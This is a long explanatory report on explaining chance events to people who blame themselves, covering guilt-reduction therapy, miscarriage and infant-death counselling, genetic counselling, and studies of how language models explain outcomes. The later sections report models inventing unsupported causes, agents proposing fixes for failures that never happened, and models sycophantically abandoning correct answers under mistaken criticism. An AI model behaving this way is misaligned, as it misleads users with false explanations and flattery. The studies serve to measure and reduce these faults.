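Her share has fallen from 90% to 10%, but the percentages can only measure how responsible she feels, because more than one cause may have been needed, as with Ted's lung cancer. They also depend on which causes she lists. If she split the flight into the airline, the cramped seat and the delay on the runway, her own share would probably shrink, although she would have learned nothing new about his death. A drunk driver could use the same method to make his own share look small.

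*Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* advises therapists to change only distorted judgements. If someone really was responsible, the therapist helps them accept it and find a way forward. Listing the causes is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because someone who blames herself for everything may never have considered the others. In a chat, an assistant could ask about those causes without putting numbers on them.

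### Going back to what someone knew

*Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction Therapy* (Norman, 2022) describes a treatment that uses a similar list along with other steps. The therapist first addresses hindsight by helping the patient remember what she knew and could do at the time. Suppose one in 200 men with a sore calf after digging and a recent flight has a clot. On Sunday, the wife could have known at most that her husband was one of those 200 men. She now knows he was the one with the clot, and she can easily feel that she knew it then. A doctor who knew the odds might well have sent him for a scan, but his wife didn't know them.

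They then go through her options and how each might have turned out. She could have taken him to hospital, where a doctor might have found the clot or might have sent him home with the same advice. The therapist shouldn't tell her that going to hospital would have made no difference, because nobody knows that. Next they consider the other causes, and then whether she intended any harm. These steps address four errors that the psychologist Edward Kubany identified in people who feel guilty after a trauma. *Exploring the impact on primary care mental health practitioners* finds the same errors in professionals who had lost a patient to suicide, so knowing about the errors in theory is evidently not enough to prevent them.

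The treatment has six sessions: two to explain how guilt works, two to go through the patient's beliefs about the event, and two to discuss what the patient values. Norman proposes that some people suffer to show that they care about what happened, and that they need a better way to show it.

*A clinical trial comparing trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy (TrIGR), a brief intervention* (Norman et al., 2022) tested the treatment with 145 American veterans who felt guilty about an event during a deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan. Most had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Half instead received six sessions of supportive therapy, in which they chose the topics and the therapist listened sympathetically without teaching techniques.

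| Result | Guilt therapy | Supportive therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear improvement in PTSD | 67% | 40% |
| No longer had PTSD | 50% | 14% |
| Clear improvement in depression | 54% | 27% |

Guilt also fell much more with the guilt therapy. This is stronger evidence than the Symptoms Clinic trial because both groups had the same number of sessions with a kind professional, so kindness and attention can't explain the difference. A later analysis, *Changes in guilt cognitions mediate the effect of trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy* (2024), suggests the therapy worked partly by changing what the veterans believed about their guilt.

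The trial doesn't show which step mattered, and examining hindsight may have contributed less than the sessions on values. Quality of life did not change in either group. More than nine in ten participants were men, and the wartime events they felt guilty about may have involved more real choices than a blood clot does. In 2022 Norman was running a small trial with veterans who felt guilty about events in the pandemic, such as infecting someone or losing their income. These are closer to the chance events people ask assistants about. UC San Diego's *Non-Inferiority Trial of TrIGR for PTSD* is designed to test whether the treatment works as well as a longer standard one.

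### After a miscarriage

After a miscarriage, doctors often say, "Nothing you did caused this." That is usually true, but how confident a doctor can be depends on what is known about the miscarriage. About half of early miscarriages involve an embryo with the wrong number of chromosomes. The error usually arises when the egg forms and becomes more common as women get older. If a laboratory has found such an error, the doctor can confidently say that the woman didn't cause the miscarriage.

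Most women don't have this test after a first miscarriage. Their doctors can still say that a chromosome error is the most likely explanation, and that there is no good evidence that carrying the shopping or having sex causes miscarriages. This is worth saying even if nobody asks. In a 2015 survey of 1,084 American adults by Jonah Bardos and colleagues, 64% thought lifting something heavy could cause a miscarriage and 76% thought a stressful event could. Of those who had had a miscarriage, or whose partner had, 47% had felt guilty.

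A woman who smoked needs a different answer. In 2014 Pineles, Park and Samet pooled the available studies and estimated that smoking multiplies the risk of miscarriage by about 1.23. The formula for the probability of causation gives 0.23/1.23, or about 19%. This is strictly a minimum, but it suggests that most smokers who miscarry would have miscarried anyway. A doctor can tell her that smoking may have contributed but probably wasn't the cause, and that stopping would help next time. Telling her that nothing she did caused the miscarriage would be kinder at first, but she might then smoke through her next pregnancy.

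Doctors in Britain generally offer tests for an underlying cause after three miscarriages, and European guidelines recommend considering them after two. If every pregnancy had a 15% chance of miscarrying, about 0.3% of women would lose their first three by chance. Roughly 1% of couples have three in a row, so chance alone might account for about a third of them. The others may have a higher risk for some reason, which doctors can sometimes find and treat. One example is antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder that makes blood clots more likely. Doctors treat it in pregnancy with aspirin and heparin.

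This policy makes sense for a health service but can be hard on a woman who has had one or two miscarriages and wants to know why. In the same American survey, 78% of respondents said they would want to know the cause of a miscarriage even if nobody could have prevented it. Most of them were imagining the situation, but the result suggests that a doctor shouldn't skip the explanation just because it wouldn't change the treatment.

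### After the sudden death of a baby

When a baby dies suddenly, parents want to know why it happened, whether they could have prevented it and whether it could happen again. *The Death of a Child, the Grief of the Parents* (2011), an American guide available from Stony Brook Medicine, lists thoughts that torment them, such as "if only I had not returned to work so soon". It recommends that the pathologist explain the autopsy in plain language and take time over the parents' questions, even though autopsies often don't reveal a cause.

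Many researchers think that sudden infant death syndrome happens when a baby with a hidden vulnerability, perhaps in the part of the brain that controls breathing and waking, is exposed to an outside stress, such as sleeping face down, during the first months of life. This would explain why most babies who sleep face down survive. Doctors have no test that can find the vulnerability in a living baby, so a clinician can usually tell parents truthfully that nobody could have known, even when it would be false to say that nothing they did contributed.

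A base rate can help to answer parents who ask whether it could happen again. In 2020 Joanna Garstang and colleagues reported on 6,608 babies born to British families who had already lost a baby suddenly. About 4 in 1,000 of the new babies also died suddenly, which is around ten times the usual rate, but 996 in 1,000 did not. A doctor who gave only one of these figures would either frighten the parents or reassure them too much. If a close relative has also died young and without explanation, doctors may offer heart checks or genetic tests, since some inherited heart rhythm disorders can kill without leaving a trace.

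### What genetic counsellors say

Genetic counsellors can often name the precise cause of a condition but still have to explain the part chance played. About 95% of people with Down's syndrome have a complete extra copy of chromosome 21, which nearly always comes from a random error in cell division. In a few per cent, the extra material is attached to another chromosome, and sometimes a parent carries this rearrangement and could pass it on again. A counsellor therefore looks at the child's chromosomes before telling the parents that the condition arose by chance.

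In cystic fibrosis, the chance lies in which copies of a gene a child inherits. A child who has the illness has usually inherited one faulty copy from each parent, and both parents are typically healthy. Each of their children has a one in four chance of inheriting both faulty copies. If they ask why their son has it and their daughter doesn't, a counsellor can explain that he inherited both faulty copies and she didn't, but not why that egg met that sperm. The parents did nothing to cause the illness, but it would be false to tell them that it had nothing to do with them. They need to know that they each carry a faulty copy before they decide whether to have another child.

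Mental illness is harder to explain because it has many causes. Jehannine Austin, a genetic counsellor in Canada, asks patients to imagine that everyone has a jar. Genes partly fill it from birth, stressful experiences add more, and a person becomes ill when it is full. Sleep, support and medication make the jar taller. This picture can explain why a sister who went through the same divorce stayed well, and it has all three features of the explanations the Liverpool patients found empowering. But nobody can measure how full someone's jar was, so the picture can't show that the divorce filled it.

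### Patients who are told it was bad luck

Grauman, Sundell and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of lifestyle-related risk communication in patients with breast and colorectal cancer*, interviewed 23 people in Sweden. Many had asked their doctors why they had cancer. The doctors often answered that it was coincidence, bad luck or unknown, and some patients were dissatisfied with this and wanted to talk about it more. One said her first question had been whether she would die and her second was "why did I get it?" She wished someone had had the time to explain.

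The complaint went beyond the word "luck". One woman said that being told she had been unlucky meant she hadn't done anything wrong, "but somehow you still feel that you want to be able to do something". Hearing about causes they could change gave patients hope of preventing a relapse, but also made them feel guilty. The patients suggested explaining that these cancers have many causes and that a healthy life lowers the risk without removing it.

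One woman in her seventies learned from a test that she didn't have the genetic marker for her bowel cancer. She still didn't know why she was ill, but the test had answered the question that mattered most to her, and she wrote to her children, "here you get the best present". The man of 44 whose mother and uncle had the same cancer might care just as much about whether his is inherited.

The participants came from patient associations, and most had been to university, so they may have wanted information more than most patients do. Grauman and colleagues also don't report how many were dissatisfied. Some patients decide for themselves that their illness was due to chance. Sparla, Flach-Vorgang and colleagues (2017), in *Reflection of illness and strategies for handling advanced lung cancer*, quote a German patient who compared cancer to being hit by a car or falling from a tree: "One gets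 it, the other does not". Patients may find this easier to accept as their own conclusion than from a doctor who seems to be ending the conversation.

### From "why" to "how" and "what next"

Some people keep asking why long after they have heard everything anyone can tell them. The psychologist Edward Watkins distinguishes two ways of thinking repeatedly about a problem. Abstract thinking is about general causes, meanings and consequences, as in "Why do I always fail?" Concrete thinking is about how a particular event unfolded and what to do next. In experiments, Watkins and Michelle Moulds found that depressed people came up with better solutions to social problems after a few minutes of thinking concretely about themselves than after thinking abstractly.

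Watkins developed an exercise called concreteness training from this idea. The person recalls one upsetting event in detail, including what they saw and heard. They look for what was particular about it, trace step by step how it developed, and notice where it could have gone differently. Then they plan a small next step. The caterer might start with the Tuesday when her client cancelled. She would recall who rang, which bills were due that week and when she first looked for other customers. "I'm no good at business" might then become "I had no other client ready". Her next step might be to ring two firms that had once asked her for a quote.

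In a 2012 trial, Watkins and colleagues randomly assigned 121 people with depression to usual care, usual care plus concreteness training, or usual care plus relaxation training. The training was mostly self-help, with a session to learn it and some phone calls. Concreteness training reduced depression more than usual care alone, but not clearly more than relaxation training did. Perhaps any daily exercise with a little support would have helped. In an earlier trial of 42 people with lingering depression, 62% recovered with a fuller therapy based on the same ideas, compared with 21% with usual care. In a larger Danish trial, published in 2020, a group version did slightly better than standard group therapy at first, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

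Asking why isn't always harmful, and the point of view people take may matter as much as the question. Ethan Kross, Ozlem Ayduk and Walter Mischel asked people to think about why a past conflict had made them angry. Those who pictured the conflict from a distance, as an onlooker would, became less upset than those who relived it through their own eyes.

The people in Watkins's trials were depressed, and many had been going over the same questions for months. Someone who asks an assistant for the first time why her company failed is in a different position. If the assistant moves straight to "what next", it hasn't answered her question and may have missed the prices that made the company fail. The Symptoms Clinic patients also needed the explanation before they were willing to try anything. The approach seems best suited to someone who has already had a proper answer and keeps returning to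 the question. Even then, a father whose child has died may have nothing to plan beyond getting through the week.

### What a chat lacks

Talking through a screen doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. When the Symptoms Clinic moved online during the pandemic, its results were much the same as in person. *Treating posttraumatic stress disorder remotely with cognitive therapy for PTSD* describes therapists making pie charts with patients remotely. In both cases, though, patients were still talking to a trained professional.

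The professional also knew much more than an assistant usually does. Before patients entered the Symptoms Clinic trial, GPs had checked their records for diseases that could explain the symptoms, and no participant later turned out to have a serious disease that doctors had missed. Someone who describes the same symptoms in a chat may never have seen a doctor. If an assistant told them that the cause was a nervous system in overdrive, it might delay the diagnosis of a tumour.

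An explanation on its own may also do little. Burton cites a German trial in which patients received extra information about their symptoms at the end of a single consultation, and it had no meaningful effect. Many chats are more like this than like the clinic, because the user asks once, reads a few paragraphs and leaves. A therapist who sees a widow again the following week can find out that she took "you couldn't have known" to mean "you should have asked" and correct the misunderstanding, but an assistant may never learn how a user understood its answer.

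The doctors in the clinic had ten training sessions before they started, and even experienced GPs found the method hard at first. In Norman's trial, therapists had weekly supervision, and supervisors listened to recordings of the sessions. Clinicians also have a duty of care. Norman cites research that links guilt after trauma to suicidal thoughts, and a therapist who hears such thoughts has to assess the danger and may need to call for help. An assistant can ask about suicidal thoughts and give a crisis line number, but it can't check on anyone in person.

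An assistant has the time that the Swedish patient wished someone had given her. It may also get the question earlier than a therapist would. The woman whose husband died of a clot saw her therapist too late to help him. If she had asked an assistant on the Sunday why his calf was aching, it could have asked whether he had recently taken a long flight and told her to get him seen that day.

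## What language models say when an outcome has no clear cause

Several research teams have tested how language models explain outcomes that have no clear cause. The models had to explain data from students' phones, price changes or made-up medical records, or choose a tool after an earlier failure. None of the teams studied conversations with people who had lost a child or a business.

### Explaining an unusual day

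In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a task much like telling a health app user why they slept badly. The data came from three studies that tracked American college students' sleep, activity and mood. The researchers picked 829 days on which one of these was at least one standard deviation below the student's own recent average, and asked the models to explain each drop. They varied the amount of data and the wording of the request, which gave them 18 explanations per day, or 14,922 in all.

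A drop of one standard deviation is common. If a student's sleep varied randomly around a steady average in a bell curve, about 16% of nights would fall at least that far below it, or roughly one a week. Many of the days therefore probably had no special cause, and when there was one, three days of tracking data would seldom reveal it.

The researchers measured epistemic overreach, where an explanation implies more than the evidence can justify. They wrote 16 yes-or-no questions of five types, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered them for every explanation. The table shows the average share of questions Claude answered "yes" when the prompt only asked what may have caused the unusual day. The ranges cover the three groups of students.

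| Type of overreach | Questions | Example | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3 | Does it name a cause that the data don't support? | 30–39% |
| Confidence | 3 | Does it present speculation as clear or likely? | 23–26% |
| Diagnostic | 3 | Does it infer a psychological state without enough support? | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | Does it treat missing data as a sign that nothing happened? | 2–4% |
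| Timing | 4 | Does it put events in the wrong order? | About 0% |

The 39% in the first row is an average over three questions, so the share of explanations that named an unsupported cause could be much higher. If every explanation with a causal fault got three yeses, that share would be 39%, but if most of them got only one, it could be nearly 100%.

Two of the researchers also scored 100 explanations by hand. They gave the same answer to 86% of the questions, but agreed on whether an explanation overreached at all only 75% of the time. Neither figure measures how far Claude agreed with them.

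The models usually described the day correctly and kept events in order. Then they added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, that nothing in the data supported. This is the same mistake as telling the 44-year-old man that the stress of his divorce gave him bowel cancer, though a wrong guess about one bad night does much less harm.

Zhu and colleagues scored the answers strictly. The prompt asked what *may* have caused the day, but they still counted "this could reflect stress" as overreach if the data contained no sign of stress. They have a good reason for counting it, even though a friend might say the same thing and mean only that stress was worth considering. Hedging a claim doesn't supply evidence for it, and a student who reads that sentence has no way of knowing that the model might have written the same about almost anyone.

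### More data and stricter instructions

To test whether models speculate less when they have more data, Zhu and colleagues gave them three amounts of data about each day. The smallest covered only sleep, activity and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest added context such as locations, academic calendars or deadlines.

In one of the three groups of students, the models overreached on about 17% of all 16 questions with or without the extra data. This group had the most personal context, including the students' own classes and deadlines. When a student has a deadline, a model can easily bring up stress, whether or not the student was worried about it. The more details a day has, the easier it is to find one that seems to explain the outcome, as with the players who made up rules about costly bananas.

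In the other two groups, the average fell as the data increased, but results varied widely between models. In one group, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 12% to 2%, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 19% to 22%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they told the models to keep to the evidence provided, mention missing data, separate observation from inference, and say when the evidence was weak. This lowered the overall score by 37% to 42%, for example from 0.168 to 0.098 in the group with the most personal context. GPT-5-nano's score fell by about 60%, but Qwen-2.5-7B's fell by only 6% to 18%. Llama's score rose in a few conditions, though only where it had been very low. The prompt was better at removing unsupported causes and diagnoses than at making the models sound less certain.

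All three models were small and far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, but stronger models may not overreach less. Llama had the lowest scores although it has only three billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it stayed closer to the data while the other two wrote fuller stories. If so, a model that writes better stories might overreach more.

### Explaining why a price moved

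There is some evidence that a larger model can be more likely to answer that nothing explains an event. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. They gave a model a market's price change from one day to the next and about a dozen recent news stories, then asked which story best explained the change. The model could answer that none did.

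A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters named a news story as the cause of 11.9% of the changes, and one with 32 billion parameters did so for 47.8%. Nobody knows the correct share, but when Yu and colleagues trained a forecasting model on each set of answers, the larger model's answers led to better forecasts of changes that had a news explanation. On one of the two markets, the correlation between forecast and actual changes was 0.53 with the larger model's answers and 0.36 with the smaller model's. This is indirect evidence that the larger model was right to name fewer causes.

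Even so, some of the explanations were poor. In one market, people bet on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. The market's estimate fell from 32% to 22.5% in a day and later recovered. The model attributed the fall mainly to a story that Ethereum was trading flat. It often gave the same story as the cause of both rises and falls in other Ethereum markets. By Lewis's test for contrastive questions, a story that fits both directions can't explain why the estimate fell rather than rose.

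A reader can't easily spot such errors from the writing. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, gave models two technical jobs and checked whether their changes worked and whether their explanations matched the measurements. In one job, the models adjusted the settings of a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer) and could observe little of what determined the result. Their changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other, they adjusted the training settings of a machine-learning model and could observe much more. There, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their changes worked. The explanations were equally coherent in both jobs. The exact figures mean little with only two jobs, but the compiler job is more like a chance event because the information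 needed to find the cause is mostly missing.

### Treatments that made no difference

In an older experiment, Carro and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the contingency judgment task, using a thousand lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. The results seem at first to show that models believe useless medicines work.

| Model | Average rating (0–100) | Share of ratings that were 0 |
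|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

The rating scale makes these results hard to interpret. The prompt defined 0 as "non-effective", 50 as "quite effective" and 100 as "totally effective", and allowed only a number as the answer. A model that was uncertain whether the treatment worked might well answer 50, which the researchers would count as a belief that the treatment was quite effective. Claude's median rating was 50. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale.

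As with people, zero wasn't always the best answer. In a sample list the researchers printed, 26 patients took the medicine and 13 recovered, while 6 did not take it and 3 recovered. With so few untreated patients, the true recovery rate without the medicine could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. "We can't tell from these records" would have been a better answer than any number. Some lists were about established medicines, such as paracetamol for fever, and the existing evidence that paracetamol works is a good reason for a model not to answer 0.

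These problems don't account for all of the results. The models rated invented medicines such as "Glimber" no lower than real ones, so knowledge of real medicines can't explain the high ratings. GPT-4o-Mini's average of 76 is also well above the middle of the scale.

The same models did better when they could answer in words. In an earlier version of the study (2024), Carro and colleagues gave them research abstracts about coincidental correlations, such as one between clean air and avocado toast, and asked for headlines. GPT-4o-Mini implied in 35% of its headlines that one thing caused the other, Gemini in 29% and Claude in 17.5%. The researchers cite 22% for press releases written by people, but those releases were about real research, where a causal reading is usually more plausible.

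The earlier version also included a test on superstitions, the closest any of these studies came to testing whether chatbots confirm hidden meanings in coincidences. In one example, Carro and colleagues told the model that breaking a mirror is said to bring seven years of bad luck and gave it two stories from believers, one in which the bad luck came before the mirror broke and one in which it had a more ordinary cause. They then asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely bad luck was after someone breaks a mirror. They counted high ratings as a sign of bias, but people have bad luck whether or not they break mirrors. To detect superstition, the researchers would have to ask how likely the same bad luck was without the broken mirror.

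Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with current models, which would probably do better on the patient lists. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested several models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on problems that combine a base rate with a test result. For example, if 1% of people have a disease and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having the disease. The models got such problems almost exactly right. But someone who asks why their company failed rarely provides figures like these, so a model that is good at the arithmetic can still invent a cause.

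### Drawing a lesson from bad luck

The most thorough study of current models, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), looked at what they do after a chance failure. Some AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, write themselves notes after each task and read them before the next one. The study tested whether bad luck leads agents to put bad advice in these notes.

Nakayashiki made up 256 routine tasks, such as exporting a company's sales records every night, and gave each task two tools that differed only in how often they worked. In one example's log, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. The model then read about a run in which an agent had chosen the better tool, and Nakayashiki decided whether that run succeeded or failed with a temporary error. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so the agent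 should clearly keep using it.

The model wrote a lesson from the run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A fresh copy of the same model then received the log, the result of the last run and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was either the lesson or a comparison text, such as an irrelevant fact. Since the fresh copy already had all the evidence, the lesson shouldn't have changed its choice.

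Averaged over 11 models, the fresh copy chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when it had the lesson from the failure. It did so in only 0.4% of cases when it knew about the failure but had an irrelevant note, and also in 0.4% when it had a lesson written after a success. When Nakayashiki paired the lesson from the failure with the news that the last run had succeeded, the figure was only 0.2%. Neither the news of a failure nor the lesson therefore had much effect without the other. The experiment can't show whether the lesson's advice mattered or only its second mention of the failure.

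### Differences between models

The models varied widely around the average. The table shows, to the nearest whole per cent, how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns cover lessons written under changed instructions that Nakayashiki tested as remedies.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson from the failure | Told to judge the decision | Same instructions after success and failure |
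|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4% | 39% | 33% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 13% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

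Each model read only its own lessons, so a high figure could mean that it wrote bad lessons or followed them too readily. Some of the lessons Nakayashiki published suggest how this happens. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Qwen 3.8 Max sensibly advised switching to the other tool if the first one fails during a run, but the fresh copy then started the next run with the other tool. Grok 4.7 titled one lesson "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone", although the long-run averages were the best evidence it had.

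In another condition, the note contained only an order to use the worse tool first. Kimi K3 never obeyed it, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 cases, yet both often chose the worse tool after reading their own lessons. So a model that ignores a bare instruction may still follow bad advice that seems to come from experience. An assistant that keeps notes about its users could have the same problem. If it wrote that the caterer failed because she grew too fast, it might advise her to stay small when she asks about her next firm a year later.

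### When failures are independent

In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson increased choices of the worse tool by about 4 percentage points in these tasks and by about 18 points in the others. This difference is in the expected direction, although the comparison is between different tasks.

With the statement, switching tools is a mistake. Without it, a recent failure could be a sign that the better tool has an unfixed fault, so switching may be reasonable caution even though the long-run record still favours that tool. Some of the 11.6% is therefore not clearly an error.

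### Two remedies

The first remedy was to add three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons. They told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if it wasn't. This lowered the average rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%.

The second remedy was to use the same instructions after successes and failures, and to let the model say that nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%. ReasoningBank's usual instructions after a failure tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes there is something to fix. The study doesn't show whether removing that assumption or letting the model recommend no change helped more. Neither remedy made much difference to Mistral Large 4.

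In all of these tests, the right response to the failure was to change nothing, so the study didn't test whether a model with either remedy would still learn from a real fault. The caterer who lost money on every event needs to hear that her prices were too low, and an assistant too ready to recommend no change might not tell her.

### Lucky successes

Nakayashiki also tested the opposite case, in which an agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work. The lesson from that success had almost no effect. The fresh copies chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and in 0.3% when given an irrelevant note.

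The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments, by contrast, rated the same gamble much more highly if it had paid off. The difference may be because the log was clear evidence against the worse tool, or because the instructions for writing lessons after a success don't include finding a fault. The run descriptions also included the agent's reason for choosing the better tool but no reason for choosing the worse one. Nakayashiki didn't test these explanations, and the result doesn't show that models are never misled by luck. A founder who describes one big success and asks what made it work won't usually have a log of 240 earlier attempts.

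### Hindsight and fault

Jhang also tested current models for hindsight bias, using 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first rated how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, Jhang told them that one outcome had happened, and asked them to set this aside and rate how likely that outcome was from the situation alone.

Unlike people, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on average rated an outcome as less likely once they knew it had happened. The instruction to set the outcome aside may have made them overcorrect. Claude's ratings were about 4 points higher when Jhang left out that instruction, but the study doesn't establish what caused the overall pattern.

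Other tests have found hindsight bias in models. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Guilherme Almeida and colleagues, who repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people. Nakayashiki also cites a 2026 study by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues, in which models' judgements about patients shifted when the models could see the full medical timeline, including what happened later. The results probably depend on the type of task as well as the age of the models. People who ask an assistant why something happened rarely tell it to ignore the outcome.

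Models may also be less inclined than people to blame someone for an illness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models' and people's responses to a scenario about giving patients medical care according to their past behaviour. On a seven-point scale, models rated a patient's fault at 2.9 on average, while people rated it at 4.8. The averages for responsibility for the disease were 3.9 for models and 5.2 for people. The difference was smaller for responsibility for the behaviour itself, which models rated at 5.4 and people at 6.0.

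The models could apparently treat someone as responsible for their actions without treating the illness as their fault. An assistant should talk to a smoker with lung cancer in much the same way, but it should also say that smoking very probably caused the disease. Ratings of fault don't show whether a model would say so.

### Requests that assume a failure

A question can also assume something false. Someone who asks "What did I do wrong?" assumes they made a mistake, and an assistant that accepts this will look for one whether or not they did.

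In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a technical version of this problem. They asked models to improve an AI agent's rules, using records in which the agent had broken none of them. The correct response was to do nothing. When the models had only one chance to propose a change, they invented failures only if three conditions were all met: the instructions assumed that failures had occurred, the records contained a pattern that looked like a rule, and the set of rules was open to additions.

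A person who asks "What did I do wrong?" may well create similar conditions. Their story usually contains something that looks like a mistake, such as a missed appointment, and there is no fixed list of possible mistakes to choose from. This is only an analogy, because editing an agent's rules is a very different job from answering a worried person.

### When the user insists

An assistant may give a good answer and then abandon it when the user disagrees. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this with five Gemini models on coding, reports and exam questions. In one test, the models answered very hard academic questions and then received mistaken criticism of their correct answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned 70% of its correct answers, whereas the stronger Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned 7.5%.

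The remedy was to have the model write down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it read the criticism. With this record, Flash-Lite abandoned only 15% of its correct answers and Argon 6%. Writing the same record after reading the criticism helped very little. Telling the models to be more stubborn made them keep more correct answers but also reject valid corrections.

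Bui took the idea from advice that people avoid outcome bias by writing down the reasons for a decision before seeing how it turns out. An assistant can't do quite the same when someone asks why their company failed, because it learns the outcome from the question. It could ask a fresh copy of itself to judge the caterer's plan without telling it that the firm failed. Bui mentions a similar method from other researchers but didn't test it on questions like hers.

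Recording the reasons for an answer might be more useful later in a conversation. Suppose an assistant has told the woman whose husband died of a blood clot that she couldn't have known what the pain in his calf meant. She replies that she killed him by telling him to rest it. If the assistant had recorded the reasons for its first answer, it might be less likely to agree with her. But it would also need to notice if she added new information, such as a doctor's warning about clots the week before.

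Bui's test users criticised code, reports and exam answers, which someone can check. The widow may be telling the assistant how guilty she feels rather than trying to correct it. None of these studies measured how often assistants confirm such guilt or argue with it, or whether they first ask what happened.

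## Writing an honest and useful answer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their assistants should talk to people, and some apply to questions like the widow's. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness that wasn't caught in time, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. They write that Claude shouldn't necessarily answer no, but could point out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared.

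Claude may therefore choose what to emphasize, as long as it doesn't create a false impression. Askell and colleagues count selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways to deceive someone, and they rule out even white lies. They also consider it dishonest to placate someone with a deliberately vague answer. An assistant breaks these rules if it invents a cause or gives a vague non-answer to avoid an awkward subject.

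Their suggestions for the pet owner come close to breaking the last rule, because the owner asked a yes-or-no question and neither remark answers it. Suppose the pet was a cat that strained in his litter tray for two days and then died of a blocked bladder. Claude could say, "If a vet had seen him on the first day, he might well have lived. But a blocked bladder looks a lot like constipation, and most owners don't know the difference." This is just as kind, and it answers the question. If a vet had told the owner to bring the cat straight back for straining, the remark about hindsight would be false, and Claude would have to leave it out.

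The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, giving no answer is better than inventing a cause, and a hedged right answer is better than either. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The assistant breaks the rules if it states a single reason as fact or says only that the reason is hard to know. It should give the reported reasons, add another possible one, and mention that neither company has confirmed any of them.

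OpenAI also has a rule against sycophancy, under which the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, so "Why did my firm fail?" and "What did I do wrong?" should get the same facts. The assistant should be generally hopeful but shouldn't sugar-coat the answer. If a man who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, "I'm sure she will" is a violation, even though many friends would say it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and "What did I do wrong?" often contains one.

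Both companies accept that their models don't always behave this way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as partly a target that training may take time to reach.

### Seven steps

These rules cover little of how to put an answer together. The sequence below combines them with research on explanation, probability and counselling, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

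1. Work out which "why" the person is asking.
2. Explain how such things happen, as far as anyone knows.
3. Say how much of it was chance, in words, and in numbers if the person wants them.
4. Judge any decision by what the person knew when they made it.
5. Name anything that is worth checking.
6. Offer a next step.
7. Stop.

Sometimes the assistant should say what to do before it explains the cause. If a family asks why they have all had headaches since they turned the heating on, the cause could be carbon monoxide, so the assistant should start by telling them to turn the heating off, go outside and call for help. It can explain the possible cause once they are out of the house.

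For the first step, the assistant can usually make a reasonable guess about whether the person wants a mechanism, a contrast or a meaning. It would be absurd to ask a grieving father to choose among them. OpenAI recommends that an assistant normally attempt an answer and say what further information would improve it, unless a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The assistant knows almost nothing about the father's situation yet, so it might first ask whether he would like to say what happened. Some people also don't want all the available information. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to talk about a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work.

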